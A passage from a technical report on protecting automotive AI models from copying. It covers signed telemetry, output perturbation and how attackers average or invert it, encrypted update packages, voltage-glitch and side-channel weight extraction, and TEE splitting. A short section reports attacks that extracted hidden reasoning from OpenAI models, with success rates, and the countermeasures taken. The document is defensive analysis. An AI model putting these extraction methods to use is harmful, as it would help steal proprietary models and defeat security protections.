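The last defence is query provenance, which means checking that the measurements in a report came from the car that sent them. The ECU that takes a measurement signs it together with the vehicle's identity, the time and a counter that only goes up. The backend rejects a report if the signature fails, the counter repeats or the values contradict the car's history, such as by showing a lower mileage than before. This stops an attacker from replaying an old report, submitting one car's data under another car's identity or making up numbers in software.

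OpenAI's response to the July campaign uses a similar idea, since the attackers had moved protected material out of its original conversation. In GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties the model's reasoning to the conversation's history and discards it if someone edits an earlier message. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, including values the model passes to other software.

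OpenAI published test results for the whole package in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The Japanese report adds that the success rate for extracting the reasoning behind the current answer fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The attackers were six AI models that saw only what an outside user would see. They changed their approach according to the responses, which makes the test stronger than most.

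The figures have limits. OpenAI ran the test itself. The two results also come from different models with different defences, so the drop can't be credited to provenance or any other single measure. The test measured leaks of hidden reasoning, but an attacker can still train a substitute model on the final answers.

OpenAI gave no rate for honest requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic put its rate below 0.1% when it announced similar measures in October, according to the same newspaper. In a fleet that sends a million reports a day, a rate just under that would mean almost 1,000 wrongly blocked reports a day. The measures also affect honest developers whose software shortens old messages. They now lose the reasoning that followed those messages, which can make answers slower, more expensive and worse. Repairs create a similar problem for cars, because a replacement ECU has a new key and a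 counter that starts from zero. The workshop needs an approved way to register it, and attackers will try to abuse that procedure.

Signed measurements can also be false. An attacker can heat a temperature sensor or connect a power supply in place of the battery, and the ECU will sign whatever it measures, just as a genuine camera will film a printed photograph. Signing still slows the attacker from thousands of invented reports an hour to the number a laboratory can produce with physical set-ups.

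### What carries over from chat services

The most directly transferable lesson is that limits on single accounts don't stop an organised copier, so the backend needs checks on groups and on the whole fleet. Sharing records also applies here, since a supplier that runs fault prediction for three car makers could spot a campaign spread across all three, but only if the contracts let it compare their logs. Traffic also needs close monitoring after a new release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

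Other methods depend on features of chat. Repeated wording can help identify suspicious queries in free text, but vehicle reports all have the same format. A fault-prediction model has no written reasoning to hide, although the supplier should withhold its intermediate scores for much the same reason. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in one campaign against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, but a small fault-prediction model could be copied with far fewer.

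The scarcity of vehicle identities gives defenders a large advantage. At four queries per identity, as in the July campaign, 200,000 queries would require 50,000 vehicle identities, or one car in twenty in a fleet of a million. An attacker could hardly buy that many communication units without being noticed, although they could open that many chat accounts.

The attacker most likely to get around all these defences is a partner who behaves normally. A fleet operator with 5,000 trucks and one prediction per truck per day has 200,000 pairs of measurements and predictions after 40 days, provided it can also read the measurements from its own trucks. Every identity is real, every report is signed and the traffic is normal, so there is nothing to detect. Most of the pairs will show healthy trucks, which makes them less useful than chosen queries, but if 1% show a predicted fault, the operator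 still has 2,000 examples of predicted faults. OpenAI's new usage rules forbid customers to use its outputs to build a competing model, even on someone else's behalf, and require resellers of direct access to get approval first. A car maker can put similar terms into its partner contracts and give each partner only as much detail as the job requires.

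## Can limiting or altering a model's answers prevent copying?

The simplest defence that changes what a query reveals is to give each partner only the detail it needs. An owner can also distort the answers, mislead suspicious users or make each query use up some of the sender's resources. No published defence of this kind prevents copying by an attacker who knows how it works, but these defences do make copying harder, by widely varying amounts. In the clearest measurement, random noise makes an attacker send about 16 times as many queries. A distortion that never changes the top class does not hinder an attacker who uses only the labels.

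### Returning less detail

Replacing confidence scores with a hard label removes the most information, but the benefit depends on how much information the scores contained. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier whose top score was above 0.99999 on at least half of the pictures, so those scores revealed little more than labels would. The substitute reached 81.4% accuracy with scores and 81.6% with labels, so hiding the scores would not have hindered the copying. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, object that withholding scores can also hurt honest users, because some applications need the uncertainty estimates.

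Rounding keeps some of the detail, and an attacker can recover much of the rest. Take the illustrative drowsiness score from earlier, with an eyelid weight of 4, a head weight of 2 and an offset of −3, and suppose the model rounds it to one decimal. The original three queries no longer work, because the first score, 0.047, becomes 0.0, and its log-odds are infinite. But the attacker can search for the points where the rounded score changes. With the head upright, it goes from 0.4 to 0.5 where the true score is 0.45, at an eyelid closure of 0.700. It goes from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true score is 0.65, at a closure of 0.905. The log-odds at these points are −0.20 and 0.62, which gives the eyelid weight:

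$$\frac{0.62-(-0.20)}{0.905-0.700}=\frac{0.82}{0.205}=4.0.$$

Ten halvings of the search range locate each point to within a thousandth, so recovering the weight takes about 20 queries instead of two. A score rounded to one decimal has ten boundaries where the output changes, but a hard label has only one, so it hides the weight's absolute size.

Delaying answers slows an attacker who needs each one to choose the next query, but it removes no information. Aggregating answers removes some information. If a DMS reported only the average gaze over each second, a 30-frame-per-second stream would yield 3,600 readings an hour instead of 108,000. The attacker would lose proportionally less information than readings, because neighbouring frames show almost the same face.

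### Perturbation as an optimisation

Deliberate perturbation changes the scores so that they mislead a substitute. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Let $p(c)$ be the true score for class $c$ and $\tilde p(c)$ the score the model returns. In the simpler of their two versions, the owner solves

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \sum_c \tilde p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

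subject to

$$\sum_c\lvert\tilde p(c)-p(c)\rvert\le\epsilon,\qquad \arg\max_c\tilde p(c)=\arg\max_c p(c),\qquad \sum_c\tilde p(c)=1,\qquad \tilde p(c)\ge 0.$$

The logarithm is most negative for the classes with the lowest true scores, so minimising the sum shifts weight towards the least plausible classes. The first constraint limits the total change, the second keeps the top class the same, and the other two keep the result a valid set of scores. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

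For example, a picture might have true scores of 0.70 for "distracted", 0.25 for "attentive" and 0.05 for "drowsy", and the owner might have a budget $\epsilon$ of 0.4 for changing them. Any score moved between labels counts twice against the budget, once as a decrease and once as an increase, so the owner can move 0.2. Moving score to "drowsy" lowers the sum by $\ln(0.70/0.05)=2.64$ per unit if it comes from "distracted" but only 1.61 if it comes from "attentive", so the owner takes the whole 0.2 from "distracted".

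| | Distracted | Attentive | Drowsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Returned, budget 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Returned, budget 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

With a budget of 0.8, taking the full amount from "distracted" would give "drowsy" the highest score. The best permitted solution takes 0.25 from "distracted" and 0.15 from "attentive". This ties "distracted" with "drowsy", so the owner must leave "distracted" very slightly ahead. A substitute model trained on the middle row learns that "attentive" and "drowsy" are equally likely for this picture, although their true scores differ by a factor of five.

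Other defences choose how to alter the scores based on the effect on the attacker's training. Mazeika and colleagues train a stand-in for the attacker's substitute and calculate which scores would push its weights furthest in a harmful direction. They prove that the optimal rule is to move score from the least harmful classes to the most harmful one until the change reaches the allowed limit. Their method can change the top class, so some honest users get wrong labels.

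ADS-C also uses a stand-in, but limits the distortion separately for each picture. For every rival class, it calculates how strong the distortion could get before that class overtook the top one. It then stays just below the smallest of these limits, so the label never changes. Each query requires two extra runs of a small network.

### What the strongest recent defences achieve

ADS-C lowered the accuracy of copies trained on the distorted scores by 13 to 30 percentage points. The copies also matched the target less closely, with fidelity on CIFAR-10 falling from 83% to 52%. The attackers had 50,000 unlabelled pictures from the target's own training set, or 100,000 for the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. Having this data favours the attackers, which makes the result stronger.

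*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the logits, the raw numbers that a network turns into scores. The defense is intended for accounts that a detector has already flagged. The same amount of noise can ruin one model and barely affect another, so Caliber scales it by the typical gap between a model's top two logits. The owner picks a target accuracy, and the defended model's accuracy is within about 1% of that target on average.

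In the main image test, the noise cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier's answers from 64.0% to 47.2%. The accuracy of a copy with the same architecture fell from 61.0% to 50.2%. The copy was still more accurate than the noisy answers it learned from, because training on many images averages out part of the noise. The classifier lost 16.8 points and the copy lost 10.8, so an honest user flagged by mistake would lose more accuracy than the attacker.

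D-ADD, the detector by Mei and colleagues that gives suspicious accounts random labels, has the strongest results. Substitutes of a CIFAR-10 classifier were only about 10% accurate, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. In the same comparison, an attacker who sent unrelated photographs could still build substitutes with 68.5% to 77.2% accuracy against three earlier defences.

| Defence | Target and answers used | Substitute's accuracy, no defence | Substitute's accuracy, with defence | Cost to honest users |
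|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-C | CIFAR-10, scores | 81.4% | 51.8% | Distorted scores, correct labels |
| ADS-C | CIFAR-100, scores | 47.3% | 30.0% | Distorted scores, correct labels |
| ADS-C | Tiny-ImageNet, scores | 47.8% | 34.5% | Distorted scores, correct labels |
| ADS-C | CIFAR-10, labels only | 81.6% | 81.6% | Distorted scores, correct labels |
| Caliber | CIFAR-100, scores | 61.0% | 50.2% | 16.8 points of accuracy, if flagged |
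| D-ADD | CIFAR-10, scores | 87.1% | 12.4% | No measured loss of accuracy |
| D-ADD | CIFAR-10, labels only | 89.0% | 10.2% | No measured loss of accuracy |
| D-ADD | CIFAR-100, scores | 49.3% | 3.2% | 0.4 points of accuracy |

Mei and colleagues found that D-ADD did little harm to honest users, but those users' pictures came from the same collection as the training data. In a separate test of the detector alone, honest users sent pictures of the same kinds of object from another collection. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest queries, the detector missed 3% to 6% of the attacker's. An owner who used that threshold would give random answers to the wrongly flagged queries.

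### How adaptive attackers recover

Random noise averages to zero, so an attacker can send the same picture $M$ times and average the answers. If the noise in one answer has variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the average has variance $\sigma^2/M$. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining repeated answers to one picture has a smaller worst-case error. In their experiment, the substitute's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one query per picture to 56.9% with four and 60.4% with sixteen (400,000 queries for 25,000 pictures), almost the 60.5% it reached without the defence.

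The owner can make the noise depend on the picture, so that an exact repeat returns the same answer. With this change, sending the same picture sixteen times gained the attacker nothing. But the attacker can still send slightly altered copies of a picture, each of which gets new noise, and average the answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls this a smoothing attack.

Needing 16 times as many queries matters more when queries are scarce. In the earlier backend example, an attacker with 2,000 vehicle identities and one answer a day from each needed 100 days to make 200,000 queries. Making 16 times as many would take over four years. Noise and quotas therefore strengthen each other, although the noise in this experiment was strong enough that it reduced the model's accuracy for a flagged user by a quarter.

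A distortion that follows a fixed rule is open to a different attack, in which the attacker works backwards from the altered scores to estimate the true ones and relabels the data with those estimates. Suppose the attacker knows the rule and the budget, and receives the scores (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) from the example above. Only two sets of true scores could have produced these: (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.70, 0.05, 0.25). If both are equally likely, the best estimate is their average, (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). This recovers the top score exactly and halves the total error from 0.4 to 0.2.

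Tang and colleagues call this the Bayes attack. The attacker computes what the defence would return for many possible scores, then replaces each answer received with the average of the scores that produce a matching answer. Tang and colleagues' second defence maximises the uncertainty left about the original scores after the best possible recovery. They report that it resists such attacks better than earlier methods and affects honest users less.

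It is even easier for an attacker to ignore the scores and use only the labels. ADS-C never changes a label, so this attacker gets exactly what an undefended model would return. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) made the same objection to older defences that leave the top class unchanged, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*. Their labels-only attack, which generates its own images, used about 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for its predecessor. This attack produced the 89.0% in the table.

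To hurt an attacker who sees only labels, the owner has to return wrong labels, which honest users then receive too. Ullah and Khojasteh measured this trade-off by letting the defense change the top class on a random 10% of inputs. The substitute trained on labels alone lost about 8.5 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the target lost 7.9 and 6.4 points respectively. They consider a defense that harms the target as much as the substitute no better than deploying a worse model, and these results are close to that.

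D-ADD avoids this trade-off by changing labels only for accounts with unusual queries, so an attacker must send queries that look ordinary to evade it. Mei and colleagues tested an attacker who mixed 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures with unrelated ones, and the defence held the substitute to 27.5%. They count this as a success because the attacker would have done better with the genuine pictures alone. But a substitute trained only on answers to those 5,000 pictures reached 70.5%, and D-ADD is unlikely to flag an account that sends only those pictures.

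They also concede that an attacker could spread the queries over thousands of accounts. In the CIFAR-10 test, D-ADD kept a history of 16 queries for each account. Sending 50,000 queries in batches of that size would take 3,125 accounts, far fewer than the campaigns against Claude used.

### Making each query cost something

A proof-of-work scheme keeps the answers correct but makes the caller's computer solve a puzzle before it receives one. *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists one such scheme, by Dziedzic and colleagues (2022). According to *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the scheme estimates how much each query reveals and makes callers spend more time on puzzles as they send more queries.

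A puzzle of fixed difficulty adds little to the cost of an attack. Suppose a backend demands one second of work from one processor core for each query. A driver's app that fetches one diagnosis a day won't be noticeably slower. An attack of 200,000 queries would take 56 hours on one core, or 33 minutes on 100 rented cores, and would cost under €3 at an illustrative €0.05 per core-hour. A one-minute puzzle would raise the cost to about €170, but would also annoy every honest user. Puzzles that get harder with use are a better deterrent against a single account, but an attacker with 2,000 identities can spread the queries so that each identity gets only easy puzzles. The communication units in the earlier example cost that attacker €200,000, so scarce identities are a much stronger barrier than computing time.

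Proof of work is unsuitable inside the car because the legitimate recipients of a DMS signal are other ECUs that must receive it within a fraction of a second.

### Why altered answers conflict with driver monitoring

Zhao and colleagues note that protecting a model without degrading it is particularly difficult in high-stakes applications. A DMS is one of these, and its video input makes the problem harder. When a driver keeps still for about half a second, an attacker with access to the gaze stream gets 16 nearly identical frames and can average out the noise without extra queries. Tying the noise to the image doesn't help, because tiny differences between frames produce new noise each time. Only an error that stays the same for seconds would survive averaging, and such an error in the gaze angle would also mislead any safety function that used it.

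There is also little evidence on gaze models, because all the experimental results above come from classifiers. A gaze model outputs an angle, so a defence has no top class to preserve. *Model Privacy* (2025) extends the theory of these defences to regression, which covers models with continuous outputs.

**Downstream functions may need calibrated scores.** If "drowsy" scores are calibrated, about 70% of the frames that score 0.7 show a drowsy driver. Suppose lane support becomes more sensitive when that score passes 0.6. The larger budget in the three-class example lowers a true top score of 0.70 to 0.45. If the top class is "drowsy", lane support doesn't react, even though the label is still correct. Keeping the top class therefore protects only the functions that use just the label.

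**A changed label can delay a warning.** Suppose a defence randomly changes 1% of "distracted" frames to "attentive". A 3.5-second look at the floor spans 105 frames, so the chance that at least one changes is $1-0.99^{105}$, or 65%. If the system uses the shortest cutoff the EU rules permit for ignoring brief glances, 50 milliseconds, two changed frames in a row would restart the warning timer, which happens in about 1% of such looks. The warning can then come up to 3.5 seconds late, and a car at 50 km/h travels 49 metres in that time. A distortion calculated from the picture could do more harm than random changes, because similar frames would tend to change together.

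**Some defences may mistake an honest driver for an attacker.** *DivQAT* (2025) describes adaptive misinformation, an earlier defence that treats a low score as a sign of attack and adds heavy noise to the answer. In a car, a low score is more likely to come from sunglasses, poor light or a face unlike those in the training data than from an attack. The defence would therefore worsen monitoring for the drivers whom the system already monitors poorly. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), it also reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, a CIFAR-10 model, from 91.6% to 85.1% at the strictest setting. Wang and colleagues advise providers not to use their own method, which degrades answers to flagged accounts, in safety-critical deployments. A DMS supplier should follow that advice and give every driver the same monitoring.

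### What a supplier can safely coarsen

The supplier can still limit what the DMS outputs, as long as its internal warning logic uses the exact values. The table is a starting point, and the right choice for each signal depends on how other ECUs use it.

| Signal | What can leave the DMS | What must stay exact |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks and frame-by-frame scores | Nothing | The values inside the DMS |
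| Gaze angles | A zone such as "road", "mirror" or "lap", if another ECU needs it | The time of each change of zone |
| Drowsiness score | A few levels that match the thresholds in other ECUs | The time of each change of level |
| Driver state | The state | The state and its timing |
| "Face not visible" and fault flags | The flags | The flags and their timing, because other ECUs must know when the driver state is unreliable |

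Coarse signals still reveal information about the exact value whenever they change. Suppose a DMS rounds gaze to steps of 5 degrees and a driver follows a dot that moves 10 degrees a second. Each time the rounded angle changes, the attacker knows the unrounded angle to within about a third of a degree. A sweep across 40 degrees takes four seconds and gives eight such readings, compared with 120 from the exact stream. By this count, the attacker needs about fifteen times as much recording time to collect the same number of readings. Sending only three or four gaze zones would increase that time further.

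Any change to a signal that another ECU reads needs a safety analysis. The supplier and the car maker should list every function that uses the signal, with the error and delay each can tolerate, and compare these limits with the largest error and delay the defence can cause. Comparing them with the average would hide rare errors, such as the one look in a hundred that restarts the timer. They should also consider what happens if the defence fails, for example by repeating an old value. They then need to rerun the warning tests with the defence switched on, including tests at night and with drivers wearing sunglasses. Random noise makes this harder because a test that fails once may pass when repeated. If no other ECU reads the signal, the supplier only has to confirm that nothing depends on it before removing it.

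## How can a model be protected in the ECU and in the update package?

Query limits and coarser outputs don't protect against an attacker who can copy the model file, because that attacker doesn't need to query the model. Suppose copying a gaze model through queries costs €50,000 and reading it out of a second-hand ECU costs €5,000. A defence that tripled the cost of querying would still let an attacker get the model for €5,000.

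*SoK*, the survey of attacks on AI in phones, describes a search of three app stores in which between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection. A supplier should therefore estimate how hard it would be to steal the model file from its own ECU before it pays for query defences.

### Where the model is readable

A model is readable wherever its weights are unencrypted, or wherever an attacker can reach both the encrypted weights and the key. The table follows a DMS model through a typical update chain.

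| Place | Who might read the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's build server | Engineers, intruders | Strict access control, since the conversion software needs the readable model |
| Supplier's archive | Administrators, anyone with a backup | Encryption, with the keys on a separate system |
| Car maker's backend | Car maker's staff and contractors | Encryption by the supplier before delivery |
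| Package in transit | Anyone who records or downloads it | Encryption of the package itself |
| Communication unit and gateway | An owner who has broken into them | Decryption only in the DMS's own ECU |
| ECU storage | An owner who removes the storage chip | Encryption with a key tied to the processor |
| ECU memory | Privileged software, probes on the circuit board | Isolated or encrypted memory |
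| Accelerator | An owner with measuring equipment | Shielding, and calculations that leak less |

The car maker can test an encrypted package on real ECUs, so it doesn't need a readable model. An encrypted connection between the backend and the car protects the package only until it reaches the communication unit. If the unit stores the package in readable form, anyone who controls the unit can copy the model.

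Even a well-protected model must be decrypted before it runs, because the chip can't normally calculate with encrypted weights. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI hardware by Potluri and Koushanfar, describes accelerators that fetch their weights from a separate memory chip. In these designs, the weights cross the circuit board whenever the network runs, and encryption in storage doesn't protect them during that transfer.

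### Signing and encryption

To sign a package, the supplier calculates a short fingerprint of it and processes the fingerprint with a private key. The ECU checks the resulting signature with the matching public key, which doesn't need to be secret. The signature shows where the package came from but doesn't hide its contents. Encryption hides them, but it puts a secret key in every car, where the owner has years to look for it.

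A common arrangement uses two layers of keys. The supplier chooses a random content key $K$ for each release and encrypts the package $M$ with it once. It then encrypts $K$ separately for each vehicle $v$, with that vehicle's own key $k_v$:

$$C=\text{Enc}_K(M),\qquad W_v=\text{Enc}_{k_v}(K).$$

Every car downloads the same encrypted package $C$ and its own small encrypted key $W_v$. Suppose the model is 20 megabytes and the fleet has one million cars. Encrypting the whole package separately for each car would produce 20 terabytes. With two layers, the supplier needs only one 20-megabyte file and 100 megabytes of encrypted keys, at 100 bytes per car. The supplier signs the encrypted package, and the car maker can add its signature without being able to read the model.

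Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues took apart Tesla's driving computer and found a similar design, described in *Glitching AP4*. The computer downloads encrypted weights and requests the weight key from Tesla's servers. The servers encrypt the key for that computer and sign the reply. A dedicated processor checks the signature and decrypts the key, and the computer then stores it encrypted under a secret tied to its chip. To run the network, the computer decrypts the weights inside the accelerator's secure memory, and the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

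### One key for the fleet, or one for each car

Giving each vehicle its own key helps after an attack has succeeded. It doesn't make the current model harder to steal, because all the cars hold the same weights and a successful attack on any one of them is enough.

| Event | One key for the whole fleet | One key per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts the key from one ECU | Can open this package and all later ones, without needing a car | Can open later packages only while the backend keeps serving that car |
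| The supplier discovers the theft | Has to replace the key in every car | Stops issuing content keys to that car |
| Someone sells a scrapped ECU | The buyer can extract a key that still works | The backend can already have cancelled the key |

The supplier still needs a new content key for every release. Otherwise a thief who obtained $K$ once could open the next package too.

A key is safest in a hardware key slot, a part of the chip that uses the key for calculations but doesn't let software read it. An attacker who takes over the processor may still be able to make the slot decrypt data, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

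An attacker may be able to bypass all of this through a debug port. Engineers use these ports to read a chip's memory or internal registers during development and testing, and the ports must be locked before the car is sold. Software locks can fail. NCC Group's *Technical Advisory Tesla Telematics Control Unit ADB Auth Bypass* describes a communication unit with an externally accessible USB port. Tesla had blocked debugging through this port on production cars, but NCC Group got around the block and gained full control of a unit running 2025 firmware. The advisory doesn't concern AI models, but it shows why a package should stay encrypted until it reaches the DMS's own ECU.

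Workshop tools that install software offline may carry packages for many vehicles. They should pass the packages on still encrypted and never hold a key that decrypts them.

A scrapped ECU contains both the model and the means to decrypt it. Tying the storage key to the processor prevents a buyer from decrypting the model from a removed storage chip, but the buyer can still power up the complete unit on a bench and attack it there. Older units can be easier targets. Kühnapfel and colleagues note that only later generations of Tesla's computer encrypt their storage. A supplier that reuses most of a network across generations should assume that the network is only as well protected as it is on the oldest hardware.

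A differential update carries only the changes between the old model and the new one, which saves data. If the update is readable, anyone who has the old model can rebuild the new one. Encrypting the update prevents this only if the ECU also decrypts the old model, applies the changes and encrypts the result inside protected memory. The size of an encrypted update can still reveal roughly how much of the network the supplier changed.

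### Reading a model from memory

An attacker who can copy the ECU's memory while the network runs may not need any keys. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that reconstructs a network from snapshots of a computer's main memory and graphics memory. The tool is meant for investigators, for example to examine the model of a self-driving car that misread a sign. It recovered all 30 test models exactly, including one with about 94 million parameters, and took at most about six hours for each.

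The tests ran on ordinary computers with TensorFlow and PyTorch, two standard AI frameworks whose data structures the tool recognises. An ECU usually runs a converted model in more compact software, so an attacker would have to adapt the tool. The attacker would also have to take the snapshot, which isolated memory is meant to prevent.

### Fault injection on a production driving computer

In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip at a chosen moment so that it makes a mistake, such as accepting a false signature. Kühnapfel and colleagues attacked the driving computer Tesla introduced in 2023 by briefly lowering the supply voltage of its security processor during start-up. When the timing was right, the processor accepted their certificate in place of Tesla's, and the computer ran software of their choice.

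The Berlin researchers succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts, about once in 206, or roughly every six seconds at 33 attempts a second. They measured the rate on only one chip, and the preparation takes far longer than the attack, because someone has to remove the computer from the car and modify its circuit board. Much the same method had worked on the previous generation, and they found no new countermeasures. Their earlier Chaos Computer Club talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, described using voltage glitching to extract code, user data and the key with which the computer identifies itself to Tesla's servers.

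On the newer computer, an attacker can extract that identity key and also the key that decrypts the weights. The chip's root key seems to be safe. Kühnapfel and colleagues attribute the difference to the hardware using the root key without ever placing it in memory that software can read, while the decrypted weight key passes through such memory. They recommend hardware key slots wherever possible. The accelerator's secure memory protects the decrypted weights, but someone with the weight key could still decrypt the downloaded copy outside the car.

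A supplier choosing a chip for a DMS should ask whether anyone has tested it against voltage faults. Chips can include sensors that detect a sudden drop in voltage, and start-up code can repeat each check after a random delay. Both slow the attack, but an owner with enough time can keep trying.

### Measuring the chip from outside

If the attacker can't read the weights or the keys, the chip's power draw and radio emissions may still reveal something. A convolutional layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products one after another:

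$$s_j=s_{j-1}+w_j x_j .$$

The emissions depend partly on how many bits change when the chip replaces $s_{j-1}$ with $s_j$. Suppose the sum so far is 4, the input is 2, and the weight is 1, 2 or 3. The new sum would be 6, 8 or 10. In binary, 0100 would become 0110, 1000 or 1010, which changes one, two or three bits. The attacker measures many runs with different known inputs and predicts the bit changes for every possible weight. The attacker then picks the weight whose predictions best match the measurements and moves on to the next one.

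*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used this method against a version of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, on two Nvidia Jetson boards. These are small computers for running AI in devices such as cameras and vehicles.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
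| Layers covered | 2 | 1 |
| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The full network has millions of parameters. At six minutes each, one million weights would take a single machine about 11 years, though an attacker can divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues say that a complete extraction was beyond their computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. On the Orin Nano, the deeper layers add four products at a time, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. The network's weights were also random rather than trained.

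Trained networks are harder to attack. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* estimated the noise in those measurements and simulated the same kind of attack on a trained EfficientNet. With 12.24 million measurements, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's. Deeper layers are harder because the data passing through them varies less, so the attacker has fewer differences to compare. Even without noise, 200,000 measurements weren't enough to recover all 21 layers of ResNet-18, and the computing cost more than $5,000.

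An approximate copy is easier to make, partly because rounding tends to remove the effect of small errors in individual weights. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 measurements produced a working copy of an eight-layer network. Recovering only the first few layers also helps an attacker, who can keep them and retrain the rest with less data. The resulting copy is also better for preparing attacks on the original. These simulations used floating-point networks, and the paper does not establish whether integer arithmetic, which is common in embedded chips, is easier to attack.

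*Kraken* (2026) extends the method to Tensor Cores, the units in newer Nvidia chips that do most of the computation in large networks, and begins to explore measurements from further away. But *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* points out that this attack assumes the attacker already knows the preceding weights.

Architecture is much easier to recover than weights, since each type and size of layer leaves a recognisable pattern. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) told 15 well-known networks apart by the emissions of a Jetson Nano. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) targeted Google's Edge TPU, a commercial AI accelerator, and recovered the settings of every layer with 99.91% accuracy, even for previously unseen networks. The attack requires running other models on the same device for comparison, which a locked ECU should prevent.

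Some attacks need no probe, such as DeepTheft, which infers a network's architecture from a processor's power consumption (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*). Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, warn that ordinary programs can often read a chip's temperature, power and clock speed, and that an infotainment app or update client may share a chip with the driving software. Their measurements came from a workstation, so they don't show how much an attacker could learn from a production car. An attacker who measures individual weights needs to know the architecture, but the image-classifier experiments showed that this knowledge hardly helps one who copies the model by querying it.

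Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the chip, shuffling the order of the multiplications, or masking the values with random numbers, which slows the network down. Nvidia acknowledged their findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A car maker can't follow that advice, because it would have to keep buyers away from the hardware in their own cars.

For a DMS supplier, emissions are therefore a lower priority than readable storage, open debug ports and keys in ordinary memory. An attacker measuring emissions would spend weeks in a laboratory to recover part of a network, while a successful fault attack could expose the key that decrypts all of it.

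### Running the network in a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the model even if an attacker takes over the main operating system. *TensorShield* (2025) describes a common TEE, ARM's TrustZone, which divides memory into a normal and a secure part and lets normal software reach the secure part only through a special call. If the whole network runs in the secure part, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs and has to copy the model by querying it.

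Running the model inside a TEE can slow it down, because a TEE often has little memory and no access to the accelerator. Suppose a gaze network takes 5 milliseconds per frame on the accelerator and 100 milliseconds on an isolated processor core. The system could then process only 10 frames a second instead of 30, and each gaze angle would arrive 95 milliseconds later.

Designers have therefore tried to split the network. Early designs put only the most sensitive layers in the TEE, but Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this protects the model incompletely. In TEESlice, which *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reviews, designers plan the split before training so that the private weights end up in small slices that fit inside the TEE.

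Another group of designs scrambles the weights and leaves them on the ordinary accelerator. The TEE keeps the key to the scrambling and hides the values it sends out. It adds random noise $m$ to the values $a$, the accelerator multiplies the sum by the weights $W$, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the noise:

$$(a+m)W-mW=aW .$$

The difficulty is that calculating $mW$ with fresh noise takes a million multiplications for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, which is as much work as the TEE was meant to offload. Practical designs prepare a few noise vectors and their products with $W$ in advance and mix them in random proportions. With ten stored vectors, the TEE needs only about 20,000 multiplications.

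Saini and colleagues show that this shortcut breaks the protection. In the simplest case, the TEE hides values by adding multiples of a single stored vector, such as (1, 2). It might send out the values (3, 4) as (8, 14) the first time and (5, 8) the second. The difference is (3, 6), a multiple of (1, 2), so an attacker who repeats an input learns the direction of all the noise. Noise in that direction doesn't change twice the first number minus the second, which is 2 for the original values and for both noisy versions. The real attack handles many stored vectors and also recovers the secret reordering that scrambles the weights. It took about six minutes to recover one layer's secrets from a language model with 8 billion parameters, and the method also worked on models with up to 405 billion. The researchers assumed that the TEE was flawless, so a better chip wouldn't have helped.

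A DMS network is tiny by comparison, so its supplier may be able to avoid the shortcut or run the whole network inside the TEE. Including the accelerator in the isolated area, as Tesla does, is the cleaner solution because it leaves no split to attack. Either way, the supplier has to measure the delay on the actual chip, with the other software running, and repeat the warning tests.

### AI that reads firmware

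Many products rely partly on compiled software being hard to understand. This difficulty stopped researchers who tried to read the parameters of Apollo's localisation filter from its compiled file, but it is now a weaker obstacle.

Decompilation means turning a finished program back into source code that people can read. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported on 15 October that AI now easily decompiles video games, which used to be extremely difficult and slow. The hobbyist site decomp.dev closed as a result. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) also reports that AI coding models have made it much easier to take games apart and adapt them to other machines.

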